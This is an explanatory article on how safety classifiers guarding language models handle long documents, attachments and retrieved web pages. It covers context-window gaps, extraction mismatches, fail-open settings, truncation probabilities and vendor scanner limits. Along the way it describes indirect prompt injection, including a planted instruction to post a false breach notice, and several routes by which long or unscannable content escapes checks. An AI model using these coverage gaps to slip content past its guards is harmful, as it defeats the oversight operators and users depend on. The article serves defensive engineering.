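# How safety classifiers handle long documents, attached files and retrieved text

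## What a guard model is and why it sees less than the model it protects

A guard model is a classifier that checks the text going into or coming out of a language model and labels it safe or unsafe. It is separate from the model that answers the user (the protected model) and usually far smaller. Developers add one because training a language model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for adding detectors to Google's Gemini models.

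Language models read text in tokens, each about four characters of English, and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The models people talk to now have windows of up to around a million tokens, while some widely used guards can still take in only 512, which is less than a page. This difference matters little for a two-sentence chat message but a great deal for an attached contract, a code repository, or retrieved content, meaning text the system fetches itself, such as web pages and search results.

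### Where a guard sits and what it looks for

In input filtering, a guard reads the user's message before the protected model answers it. In output filtering, it reads the reply before the user does. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* model card describes a guard that can do both, and doesn't present either as the right choice. Input filtering catches unsafe text early, while output filtering gives the protected model a chance to answer a bad request harmlessly, in which case nothing needs blocking. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

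An output guard may read the reply together with the input that prompted it, since a list of quantities and temperatures can look innocent without the question. Such a guard is called an exchange classifier. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a study of guards on long inputs, defines output checking this way, with the user's query joined to the model's response. A document that was too long for the guard at the input check can therefore be part of the text again at the output check.

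Retrieved content arrives between the user's prompt and the model's response. When a model opens a web page or reads a mailbox, it takes in text that the user did not write and may never have seen. A developer can pass that text through a guard model before adding it to the conversation.

A guard often has to detect different things in documents and retrieved text than in a user's message. A user may ask for something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, and the harm is clear from the subject. Llama Guard 4 sorts such content into 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to misuse of code interpreters. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in a document or page that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. The instruction may be about something ordinary, such as forwarding an invoice or changing an address. The problem is that it comes from whoever planted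 it, not the user.

Llama Prompt Guard 2, also from Meta, is meant to detect attempts to take over the model. According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card, it labels text malicious when the text explicitly tries to override the developer's or user's instructions, whether or not the content is harmful or the attack would work. This definition excludes a blunt request for a bomb recipe, as well as a planted sentence that asks for something without claiming to override anything. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. That seems reasonable, since manuals, forms and recipes consist largely of instructions.

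Developers worried about both harmful content and prompt attacks need a check for each. In the Llama Guard 4 model card, Meta refers readers to Prompt Guard 2 for prompt attacks and warns that Llama Guard 4, as a language model, may itself be vulnerable to them.

### Small encoders and fine-tuned language models

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small encoder classifier. It reads its whole input in one pass, relates every token to every other, and produces a score for each label instead of writing text. The two versions have 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and are built on Microsoft's DeBERTa encoders. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, the model needs no special prompt and labels each input "benign" or "malicious". Developers cannot tell it in words what to look for. To change what it counts as an attack, they have to train it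 further, and Meta recommends using data from their own application. Both versions can read at most 512 tokens at a time. Newer guards built on ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, can read up to about 8,000.

The other family consists of general-purpose language models that a developer has fine-tuned to give safety verdicts. Those that Chen and colleagues tested have 4 to 20 billion parameters, so even the smallest is more than forty times the size of the 86M encoder. These models answer a question given in a prompt. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a prompt that contains a definition of the task, the safety policy with its categories, the dialogue so far, and the required answer format. The guard then writes a verdict and a category. All of this text shares the context window with the document being checked.

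Within this family the designs differ a good deal:

- Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters. Meta made it by cutting most of the specialised parts out of a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and training the remainder on safety data. It reads images as well as text.
- Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A streaming variant scores a reply token by token as the protected model writes it, where other open guards wait for the complete reply.
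- gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI, takes a policy that the developer writes and reasons about it before deciding. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page describes two sizes, of 21 and 117 billion parameters, though only 3.6 and 5.1 billion of them are active for any one token.

### How far apart the windows are

Neither Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 nor OpenAI's card for gpt-oss-safeguard lists a context window, so the figure has to come from the underlying model. gpt-oss-safeguard is based on gpt-oss, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page lists a window of 131,072 tokens. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss*, gives the same figure for the family, as does the *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page from LM Studio, which distributes the guard.

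Among the protected models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* covers two Claude models from 2026, and the company has since added newer ones.

| Model | Role | Context window (tokens) | Developer's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | guard | 512 | Meta |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | guard | 512 | Meta |
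| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | guard | 131,072 (underlying model) | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | guard | 131,072 (underlying model) | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | protected | 1 million | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | protected | 1 million | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | protected | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 input | OpenAI |

The largest input that GPT-6 Astra accepts is about 1,800 times the size of Llama Prompt Guard 2's context window. It is about seven times the size of gpt-oss-safeguard's window, which must also hold the policy and instructions.

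The number of images matters as well as the number of tokens. Anthropic's models accept up to 600 images or PDF pages in one request. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 mostly on prompts with a few images, most often three, and cautions that its performance may vary with many more images.

### Why guards stay small

A guard as large as the protected model, with the same context window, could solve this problem, but Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. They propose an activation probe instead, a small classifier that reads numbers the protected model already computes. Small models cost much less to use than large ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price list gives $10 per million input tokens, 250 times the $0.04 listed for the encoder on Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* page.

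If the protected model has to wait for the input guard, the guard also delays every request, including harmless ones. Meta reports that on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the 86M encoder takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the 22M version takes 19.3. OpenAI recommends the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard to developers who need lower latency, and Meta kept Llama Guard 4 small enough to run on a single processor.

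Shrinking a guard model reduces its performance. When Meta's 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions may each flag 1% of harmless English text, the larger one catches 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%, so the smaller one misses more than four times as many. Meta describes the loss as minimal, and on some other measures it is.

### Measuring a guard

Those last figures combine two separate measures, and an example shows how they relate. Suppose a guard checks 1,000 documents, 10 of them unsafe, and does as well as Meta reports for Llama Guard 4 on English text, where it flagged 69% of unsafe outputs and 11% of harmless ones. The guard would flag about 7 of the 10 unsafe documents and about 109 of the 990 harmless ones.

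*Unsafe recall* is the share of unsafe inputs that the guard flags (7 out of 10, or 70%). The *false-negative rate* is the share of unsafe inputs that it misses (3 out of 10, or 30%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags (109 out of 990, or 11%).

With an 11% false-positive rate, only 7 of the 116 documents this guard flags are unsafe, so a reviewer would open about seventeen files to find one real case. This is why operators often care more about false alarms than the rates alone would suggest. Kramár and colleagues, who worked on requests for help with cyberattacks, gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when choosing thresholds, and noted that harmful requests in that field closely resemble common and valuable defensive work. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a guard that flagged nothing would be right about 990 documents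 in 1,000.

Developers often publish an F1 score instead, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe). F1 depends heavily on how many of the test items are unsafe. Meta reports an F1 of 61% for Llama Guard 4 on its own English test set, but with the same two error rates, F1 on the thousand documents above would be about 11%. F1 also depends on the model's settings. The Qwen Team report an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on English prompts, but that average uses the better of its strict and loose modes on each benchmark, while an operator has to pick one.

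*AUROC* is calculated from scores, so it suits a guard that outputs a number that the operator compares with a threshold. Pairing each of the 10 unsafe documents with each of the 990 harmless ones gives 9,900 pairs. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the unsafe document has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. If the unsafe document scores higher in 9,405 pairs, with no ties, the AUROC is 0.95. Random scores would give about 0.5.

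Because the measure needs no threshold, it is convenient for comparing guards, but it can also hide how a guard behaves at the strict thresholds people actually use. For example, the first generation of Prompt Guard scored 0.987 on English text and the second scored 0.998, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second 97.5%. On the thousand documents, with about ten false alarms allowed, the first would find two of the unsafe ones and the second nearly all of them.

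### Too long to read, or read and misjudged

A long input can defeat a guard model by exceeding its context window. However good the guard is, some of the text then goes unchecked unless someone splits the input into smaller pieces, as Meta advises for Prompt Guard 2. Some products cut off long inputs, some refuse them, and others split them. An engineer can detect this failure by counting tokens.

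A guard can also return the wrong verdict on an input that fits in its context window and that it reads in full. Counting tokens won't catch this error, and the output looks like any other "safe" verdict. Chen and colleagues tested for the effect by placing a short labelled passage inside neutral Wikipedia text and lengthening the whole from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guards (two of them counted in both a strict and a loose mode), average unsafe recall fell by about 50 percentage points. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had the smallest drop, from 84% to 69%. At the usual ratio of tokens to words, the longest inputs are about 44,000 tokens, which is about a third of that model's context window, so lack of room cannot explain its drop.

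For guards with shorter windows, the average probably mixes the two failures, and Chen and colleagues list window limits among the possible effects of length. The distinction still matters in practice because a bigger window would not have helped gpt-oss-safeguard in this test.

The guard's developers might not have noticed the problem, because they train and test guards on short text. Chen and colleagues drew their passages from 17 public benchmarks, whose average prompt lengths range from 8 to 182 words. Recall on such a benchmark measures how well a guard handles a paragraph, and is weak evidence of how well it handles a three-hundred-page report.

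## What reaches the classifier from files, spreadsheets and web pages

Guard models classify text, so another program must first convert the files people attach and the web pages AI systems fetch into text. The protected model and the guard often get their text from different programs and at different times. If the two texts differ, the guard can classify its text correctly and still miss something in the text the protected model received.

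### A PDF

When a user attaches a contract as a PDF, the application can put the file's contents directly in its request to the model provider ("inline"), upload the file beforehand and send only an ID, or send a link from which the provider downloads the file. OpenAI's *File inputs* page and Anthropic's *PDF support* page both list these three methods. The choice matters for safety because a scanner that inspects the request gets the whole contract if it is sent inline, but only an ID or a link otherwise.

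The provider then converts the PDF into something the model can read. For models that can process images, OpenAI and Anthropic extract the text, make an image of each page and give the model both. Google's Gemini models also process PDFs visually, including charts and diagrams, up to 1,000 pages.

The images can make up most of what the model receives. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as text only and about 7,000 with the images. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude through a service called Bedrock, and one of Bedrock's interfaces, Converse, gives Claude only the extracted text unless the developer turns on citations. A developer who turns on citations to make answers easier to verify therefore also adds the images to the model's input, and has to check again whether the guard covers it.

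One guard that handles files is Model Armor, Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses. It looks for harmful content, prompt injection, sensitive data and malicious links. According to the *Model Armor overview*, it can extract and screen text from PDFs, CSV and plain text files, and the common Word, PowerPoint and Excel formats, but it does not screen images inside those files. If a contract is a scan of a paper original, the protected model can read the page images while the text extractor may find little or nothing, so a clean result is little evidence that the file is safe.

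The order of the text can differ too. A PDF stores text as fragments positioned on a page, and the extractor has to work out their reading order. On a page with two columns, one extractor may read down each column and another may read straight across, joining unrelated half-sentences. A protected model that also has the page image can often recover the right order, but a guard with only the extracted text can't. OpenAI and Google Cloud both document that they extract text, but not how they order it.

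File size is another source of difference. Google Cloud sets a 4 MB limit for Model Armor, and the service skips any larger file. Yet Google Cloud's *Document understanding* page allows PDFs of up to 50 MB for Gemini through the API, and even the 7 MB allowed for direct uploads in the web console exceeds what Model Armor will scan. OpenAI also accepts up to 50 MB per request. A file of 10 MB is therefore small enough for the model and too big for the scanner. Files that large are common, since photographs and scanned pages take up much more space than words. (A file under 4 MB can still contain more text than Model Armor's separate token limits allow.)

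### Whether the file reaches the scanner at all

Developers can call Model Armor directly or use it through another product, and these products differ in what they pass to it. Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, through which developers reach the Gemini API in Vertex AI, has a built-in connection that sends prompts to Model Armor before Gemini reads them. However, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the connection does not support screening prompts or responses that contain documents or file uploads, such as PDFs. Google Cloud tells developers to call Model Armor's own API for documents.

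As worded, the exception covers the whole prompt, including the user's typed question. A developer would have to test whether Model Armor still checks the question.

Gemini Enterprise, a different Google product with a confusingly similar name, does pass documents to Model Armor, but Google Cloud notes that Model Armor doesn't screen the images in them. A developer who has read that Model Armor scans PDFs and has switched it on in Agent Platform could easily assume, wrongly, that it scans the PDFs their users attach.

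AWS's screening service, Bedrock Guardrails, assesses the entire message by default, according to AWS. Developers can instead mark the parts they want it to check, but they can mark only text or images, even though a message can also contain a document. A developer who wants to mark a contract has to extract its text first.

Many companies send their requests to model providers through a gateway, where a scanner can check them. Since version 1.92.0, the LiteLLM gateway can send attached documents, as well as message text, to Google Cloud's scanner, Model Armor. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* page, it submits PDF, Word, Excel, PowerPoint, CSV and plain text files when their contents are included in the request itself. If Model Armor finds a violation in a document, LiteLLM always blocks the request. It can mask sensitive details in a message but not in a file, because Model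 Armor doesn't return a cleaned copy of the file.

What happens to the other attachments depends on two settings:

| Attachment | Default settings | `skip_unscannable_attachments` on | `fail_on_error` off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline image | passes unscanned | passes unscanned | passes unscanned |
| File ID or link | blocked | passes unscanned | passes unscanned |
| Document over 4 MB | blocked | blocked | passes unscanned |
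| Document, when Model Armor returns an error | blocked | blocked | passes unscanned |

The defaults are strict, apart from the one for images. But LiteLLM notes that Vertex AI recommends sending files by reference, which the defaults block. A team that follows this recommendation will soon see its users' requests fail and will want to relax a default. LiteLLM added the first setting for this purpose, and it is the safer of the two because oversized documents and scanner errors still stop the request. With either setting, the team's referenced files go unscanned.

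LiteLLM also has a logging mode that lets a team try out a scanner without blocking anyone. This mode doesn't scan inline documents, so logs with no detections provide no evidence about attachments.

Other combinations of gateway and scanner check different content. LiteLLM's *Prompt Security* page describes checking images as well as documents with a scanner from the company Prompt Security. Kong, another gateway, can also call Model Armor, but according to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* page, the inspection covers only chat prompts and responses, one message at a time.

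Some files are lists of requests. In a batch job, a company uploads thousands of prompts in one file and the provider runs them later. The LiteLLM gateway handles the prompts' contents only during the upload, so it scans each record then, under the same rules as an ordinary chat request, according to LiteLLM's *Batch API Guardrails*.

### A spreadsheet

A spreadsheet can be converted to text in more than one way, so the protected model and the guard may get quite different versions of it. This could happen, for example, when a user attaches an Excel workbook with 5,000 rows of supplier records and asks which contracts expire soon.

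For spreadsheets sent through its Responses API, OpenAI parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and gives them to the model with header information and a model-written summary. If a gateway sends the original file to Model Armor, the scanner checks different material from what the model reads. It may flag text in row 4,000, which the model never receives and which could not have affected the answer. The model also reads a summary that didn't exist when the gateway ran its check.

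Older applications may use OpenAI's Chat Completions API, which accepts only PDFs as files. OpenAI advises developers using this API to read other files in their own application and send the contents as text. This is more work, but the developer then has the exact text and can send it to the guard too.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for companies, always handles spreadsheets with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run Python code. The model might print the column names, then filter the rows by date and print the twelve that match. It reads what its code prints, in an order that depends on the question. A scan of the workbook at upload can still catch a problem, but only a scan of the tool's output covers the text that the model reads.

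Flattening a table also changes its meaning. A cell containing "30 days" could be a payment term or a notice period, depending on its column heading, and a guard may receive the value far from that heading. OpenAI's header information helps the protected model interpret such cells. Google Cloud doesn't describe how Model Armor converts rows and columns into text.

Images in other file types cause less of a mismatch between the classifier and the protected model than images in PDFs do, because the model often doesn't receive them either. OpenAI's API leaves out images and charts embedded in non-PDF files, and Gemini receives these files as plain text. OpenAI suggests converting a file to PDF if its charts matter. Converting helps accuracy, but it also gives the model page images that a text-only scanner won't cover.

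OpenAI accepts dozens of file extensions, far more than Model Armor can screen. Before launch, an operator can compare the two lists of supported types and refuse or convert any that Model Armor can't screen.

None of these sources gives a figure for how well scanners detect unsafe content in spreadsheets. Google Cloud lists Excel and CSV among the files that Model Armor can screen, but its overview has no detection rates for any file type. An operator who needs a detection rate would have to plant known examples of unsafe content in their own workbooks and count how many the scanner finds.

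### A retrieved web page

Web pages differ mainly in that their text enters the conversation after the input guard has checked the user's message. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare two hotels. The guard checks the question and correctly passes it. The assistant then runs a search and fetches a hotel's page. A program strips out the page's code and menus and returns the remaining text as a tool result, which the model then reads.

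The text also comes from someone other than the user or the operator. Microsoft's page on its screening service, *Prompt Shields*, separates user prompt attacks, in which the user is the attacker, from document attacks, its name for indirect prompt injection.

One of Microsoft's examples of a document attack is a line in a reference document that instructs the assistant to post on the company blog that the company's security has been breached. The same request could be normal if the company's head of communications typed it. A classifier that receives only the text, without its source, has no good way to distinguish the two cases.

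The Prompt Shields API therefore has one field for the user's prompt and a separate field for documents, according to Microsoft's developer guide. The service returns one verdict for the prompt and one for each document, so an application can drop a flagged search result and still answer from the others. The documents field accepts only plain strings, so the developer has to extract the text of a PDF or web page before calling the service, and can then pass the same string to the protected model. The strings have to be fairly short. An older version of Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* listed a limit of five documents with 10,000 characters in total.

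Microsoft also offers the check as a built-in control in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The control can scan for document attacks in the user's input and in the tool response. An operator who turns on only the input scan will cover attached documents but miss the hotel page.

LiteLLM can also check the results of tools called through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. With the right mode enabled, LiteLLM sends the text of each result to Model Armor before the model reads it. If Model Armor flags the result, the model gets an error message instead. Images, audio and embedded files in the result pass through unscanned.

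LiteLLM submits tool results to the part of Model Armor that checks responses. Google Cloud recommends separate settings for prompts and responses, with prompt injection as a concern for prompts and leaks of sensitive data as a concern for responses. An operator who followed this advice and then reused the response settings for tool results might not be checking them for planted instructions at all. Tool results are inputs to the model, so they need the settings recommended for prompts.

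When the provider's own search tool fetches a web page, the text may reach the model without passing through the operator's systems. In that case the operator's gateway can't check it, and the operator has to rely on whatever checks the provider offers.

### How retrieved passages change a guard's verdict

A simpler approach would be to paste the retrieved passages and the user's question together and check them all at once. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested what this does to a guard's judgment of the question. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt.)

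Researchers took 6,795 harmful requests from seven public benchmarks and had five models classify each one twice, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages added. The passages were harmless, so the right verdict stayed the same. Three of the models were versions of Llama Guard. The other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, general-purpose models that they prompted to act as guards. The main measure was the flip rate, the share of requests on which a model's two verdicts differed.

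Adding the passages flipped the verdict for 10.9% of the requests on average, and 72% of those flips went from right to wrong. Out of every 1,000 harmful requests, the guard let through roughly 80 that it had caught without the passages, and it flagged about 30 that it had previously missed. The flip rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and about nine in ten of its flips went from right to wrong.

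The researchers also tested the guards as exchange classifiers. Across 54,179 answers from eight models, adding the passages to the request changed 8.4% of verdicts. These answers had no labels, so the researchers judged a sample of 150 flips by hand and found that 64% made the verdict worse. The guards also ranked differently on answers than on requests. Llama Guard 4, the least stable guard on requests, was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers, while gpt-oss-20b went from second best on requests to worst on answers, with about 15% of its verdicts changing. A guard's stability in one position is therefore a poor guide to its stability in the other.

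A single passage caused most of the flips, and going from one passage to ten added few more. For Llama Guard 4, however, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. She et al. conclude that length is probably not the main cause of the instability. This doesn't conflict with the steep fall in recall that Chen et al. measured, because their longest inputs were much longer than ten passages.

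When the researchers added the passages to 1,569 requests that sound dangerous but aren't, the verdicts flipped about 14% of the time, mostly from "unsafe" to the correct "safe". So the passages made the guards more likely to label a request safe whether or not it was. The researchers suggest that guards may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input gets complicated, but they didn't test which explanation is right.

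Two fixes helped only a little. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason more cut its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers, and the smaller gpt-oss model often ran out of tokens before it reached a verdict. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five guards on requests and all five on answers. But for four of the five on requests, a larger share of the remaining flips was in the wrong direction.

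The study is narrower than its title might suggest. All the passages came from English Wikipedia, with no PDFs, spreadsheets or live web pages, and none contained planted instructions. It measures how harmless text interferes with a guard's detection of a harmful request, so its results don't show how often a guard would catch an attack inside a retrieved page. The evidence for this interference is good, since the effect appeared in all five models and persisted with a different search method.

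The results support checking the user's request and each retrieved document separately, as Prompt Shields does. An operator can add a check in which the guard reads the request and the documents together, to catch harms that only the combination reveals. Replacing the separate check of the request with this combined check would probably let more harmful requests through.

### Comparing the two texts

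In most of these cases the classifier worked correctly on the text it received, so testing it more thoroughly would not have found the problem. An operator can find it by recording the text that the protected model and the classifier each received, and logging any difference.

Checking that the classifier and the model received the same text is easiest when the application extracts the text itself and sends one copy to both. The operator can then store a hash (a short code calculated from the text) of what each one received and compare the two. If the hashes match, the texts were identical, and the log doesn't have to contain private documents such as contracts.

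When the provider extracts the text, usually only a rough comparison is possible, but it is still useful. Anthropic estimates that PDF text takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page, so a forty-page contract should produce 60,000 to 120,000 tokens. If the classifier received 300, the file was probably a scan, and a person can review it or the application can send the page images to a classifier that accepts images. Google Cloud's Model Armor screens standalone images, one per request, so this contract would take forty requests.

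The log should also record whether a check ran. According to Google Cloud, Model Armor returns a different code when the text was too long to check than when the check found no violation. An application that only looks for a detected violation will treat both results the same way.

Google Cloud warns that, in the Agent Platform connection, requests continue without screening if Model Armor is unreachable or fails. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, points out in its guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that an answer with no block signal does not prove that screening took place. It recommends counting skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones.

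Most differences in such a log will be harmless, such as a missing page number or a logo that only the protected model received. The operator still has to decide in advance what happens when an attachment reaches the model but no text from it reaches the classifier. If the assistant only summarises, a warning to the user may be enough. If it can also send email or change records, it is safer to hold the request until the file has been checked.

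## What happens when an input exceeds the limit

Even if an application extracts a contract correctly and sends the same text to the guard and the protected model, the text may be longer than the guard can take. The guard, or the software around it, can then reject the text with an error, truncate it (cut it to the limit and ignore the rest), skip the check with or without reporting the skip, or split the text and check the pieces separately.

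A check fails closed if the system blocks content it could not check, and fails open if the system lets that content through.

| Behaviour | What the guard checks | What the application learns | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject with an error | nothing | the check failed | closed, unless the application ignores errors |
| Truncate | the part within the limit | a verdict that looks complete | open for the rest |
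| Skip and report | nothing, or only a part | the check is incomplete | depends on the application |
| Skip silently | nothing | nothing, or a clean result | open |
| Split | everything, in pieces | a verdict for each piece | neither, if every check succeeds |

When a classifier returns an error, the request stops only if the application receiving the error is programmed to stop it. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI requests, offers several settings for operators who connect Microsoft's Prompt Shields. The default is `enforce`. Under `enforce_but_ignore_on_error`, a request continues when the scanner fails.

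Different errors also need different handling. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* page, which documents the call for submitting text to Bedrock Guardrails, lists one error for input that breaks the service's constraints and another for an account that has used up its quota. The quota error may clear by itself, but input that breaks a constraint will fail again if resent unchanged. Long documents can also cause the quota error, because AWS measures guardrail traffic in text units per second as well as requests, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025). An application that continues processing text after a quota error would fail open, letting text through unchecked, when many long documents are arriving.

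Guards that write their verdicts as text can also produce a reply that isn't a verdict. On inputs of 32,768 words, four of the guards that Chen and colleagues tested gave unparseable replies in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases. An application that only searches for the word "unsafe" will probably treat such a reply as safe.

Failing closed flags every input over the limit, and since most long documents are harmless, most of those flags are false alarms. Failing open lets these inputs through unchecked, so anyone who writes the text can avoid the check by making it long enough.

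### The arithmetic of truncation

Take an input of L tokens that contains one unsafe passage of m tokens, and a classifier that reads only the first W tokens. The passage can start at any of L − m + 1 positions, since a later start would leave no room for all of it. The classifier reads the passage whole only if it starts at one of the first W − m + 1 positions. If every start is equally likely, the probability of a complete reading is

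(W − m + 1) / (L − m + 1)

For a 512-token encoder and a 50-token passage (a sentence or two) placed at random in a 100,000-token input, the chance that the classifier reads the whole passage is 463 / 99,951, or about 0.5%. The chance that it reads at least one token of the passage is 512 / 99,951, which also rounds to 0.5%.

The same calculation for other lengths, again with a 50-token passage:

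| Input length (tokens) | Classifier reads 512 | Classifier reads 8,192 | Classifier reads 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 4.7% | 81.8% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.46% | 8.1% | 65.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.046% | 0.81% | 6.5% |

When the passage is short compared with both the window and the input, the probability that it falls entirely inside the window is close to W / L, the share of the input that the classifier reads. The detection rate can't exceed this probability. In the 100,000-token case, a classifier that caught every passage it read in full would still miss more than 99% of all passages.

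The formula's weak point is its assumption that every position is equally likely. A user who pastes in a report often types the question after it, and the newest message in a conversation comes last. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a family of small open guards, points out that cutting the start of an input discards earlier context and cutting the end discards the most recent content, and it considers truncation exploitable for that reason. Someone who plants an instruction can also choose where to put it, so against a deliberate attack the real probability may be far below the formula's.

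In other cases the formula underestimates the chance that the classifier reads unsafe text. Ten unsafe passages, placed independently, would raise the chance that it reads at least one from 0.46% to about 4.5%. If the whole input is unsafe (m = L), the formula no longer applies, and any 512 tokens will contain some of the harm.

### When the opening is enough

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) audits kNNGuard on long prompts. kNNGuard scores a prompt by its similarity to a small bank of labelled examples, using a language model's internal numbers and a separate text encoder. The encoder reads only the first 256 tokens, roughly 190 words.

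For content moderation, Ronchetti used prompts from Aegis 2.0, a dataset that covers hate speech, violence, self-harm and similar subjects. The long prompts had more than 1,000 tokens, so the encoder read at most about the first quarter of each. It still usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.811 in the tests with one language model and 0.758 in the tests with another. The encoder was the same both times, so the figures probably differ because each model counts tokens differently, which changes which prompts qualify as long.

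It made little difference which piece of the prompt the encoder read, because the harmful topic ran through the whole prompt. Ronchetti scored 256-token pieces from the beginning, middle and end separately, and their AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.83 in one set of tests and between 0.85 and 0.88 in the other.

Once the bank included long examples, the truncating encoder did better on long prompts than a replacement that read each prompt in full, averaging 0.894 against 0.847. Ronchetti's explanation is that openings cut to equal length are easier to compare than whole prompts of very different lengths, each compressed into a single list of numbers. The replacement was also a different model, so some of the gap may be unrelated to length.

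The other task was to judge whether an answer agreed with a source passage. Ronchetti took the examples from HaluBench, and each input had the passage first, then the question, then the answer. The question began after the encoder's limit in 61% to 66% of medium-length inputs (257 to 1,000 tokens) and in all of the long ones. The answer was therefore cut off in every long input, and the encoder compared only a piece of the passage with the examples in its bank.

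The encoder's AUROC on those long inputs was between 0.460 and 0.499, about the same as guessing. Truncation alone doesn't explain this, because the encoder did hardly better (0.513 to 0.523) on short inputs that it read in full, and the replacement that read everything also stayed near chance. Ronchetti concludes that this kind of similarity score is too coarse to tell whether an answer follows from a passage. The audit therefore shows how often truncation removed the text to be judged, but not how many detections were missed as a result, because the encoder was close to guessing even when it read the whole input.

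The order of the text matters for other guards too. If the input to an exchange classifier starts with a long document and the software cuts from the end, it removes the model's reply. The classifier then re-checks the start of the document, but its result appears to cover the reply. A developer can prevent this by reserving part of the window for the reply and cutting only the document.

The Aegis result is encouraging for operators who want to catch long texts that are about something harmful throughout, but not for those who want to catch a single sentence planted in a supplier's contract, because the short-passage arithmetic applies there.

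### Model Armor's limit, 2025 to 2026

Google Cloud has changed Model Armor's limits several times, and old copies of its pages still show earlier figures. According to the *Model Armor release notes*, all filters supported up to 2,000 tokens in May 2025. The documentation was inconsistent even then, because a Google Cloud overview page from the same period listed 2,000 for the prompt-injection filter but 10,000 for the harmful-content filters. The overview said that detection became less accurate beyond the limit "but no error is returned", so an application could send a ten-page report and get back a normal-looking result.

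On 28 July 2025, Google Cloud raised the injection filter's limit to 10,000 tokens and introduced a code that indicates when detection was skipped. On 25 August 2026, it raised the limit to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters.

| In force from | Injection filter's limit (tokens) | Approximate PDF pages | Result over the limit, if the filter finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2,000 | 1 | no error |
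| July 2025 | 10,000 | 3 to 7 | code for skipped detection |
| August 2026 | 65,536 | 22 to 44 | code for skipped detection, with the reason |

The page counts use Anthropic's estimate of tokens per PDF page.

Google Cloud's filters for prompt injection, harmful content and child sexual abuse material each accept up to 65,536 tokens. One copy of its quotas page lists 10,000 for the injection filter, but that was the limit before a change, and a dated release note confirms the 65,536 given in another copy. The sensitive-data filter has a limit of 0.5 MB, which is about 130,000 tokens of English and fewer in languages whose characters take up more bytes.

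A plain-text file in English at Model Armor's 4 MB size limit contains about 1 million tokens, sixteen times as many as the injection filter covers.

The code name `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` is slightly misleading. If a filter finds a violation in an over-long text, it reports a match as usual, and it returns this code only when it finds nothing. The filter therefore examines at least some of the text, which is closer to truncating it with a warning than to skipping the check. Google Cloud's definition of the code also covers server errors and permission problems. A separate message now identifies an exceeded token limit.

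Suppose a contract has 100,000 tokens of English and no violations. The sensitive-data filter can process it, but it exceeds the injection filter's limit. Google Cloud's *Enum InvocationResult (0.4.0)* describes a field that shows whether all the filters ran, separately from whether any found a match. For this contract, the field should read `PARTIAL`.

Operators of Google Cloud's Model Armor can write exclusion rules, which are lists of words or patterns that suppress known false alarms. Model Armor applies these rules only to the first 130,000 tokens. If the text is longer and a filter finds a match that the rules don't cover in that portion, the filter returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of a match. Google Cloud presents this as the safe choice because Model Armor can't rule out that an exclusion rule would have applied later in the text. It is safe only if the application stops when a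 check is skipped.

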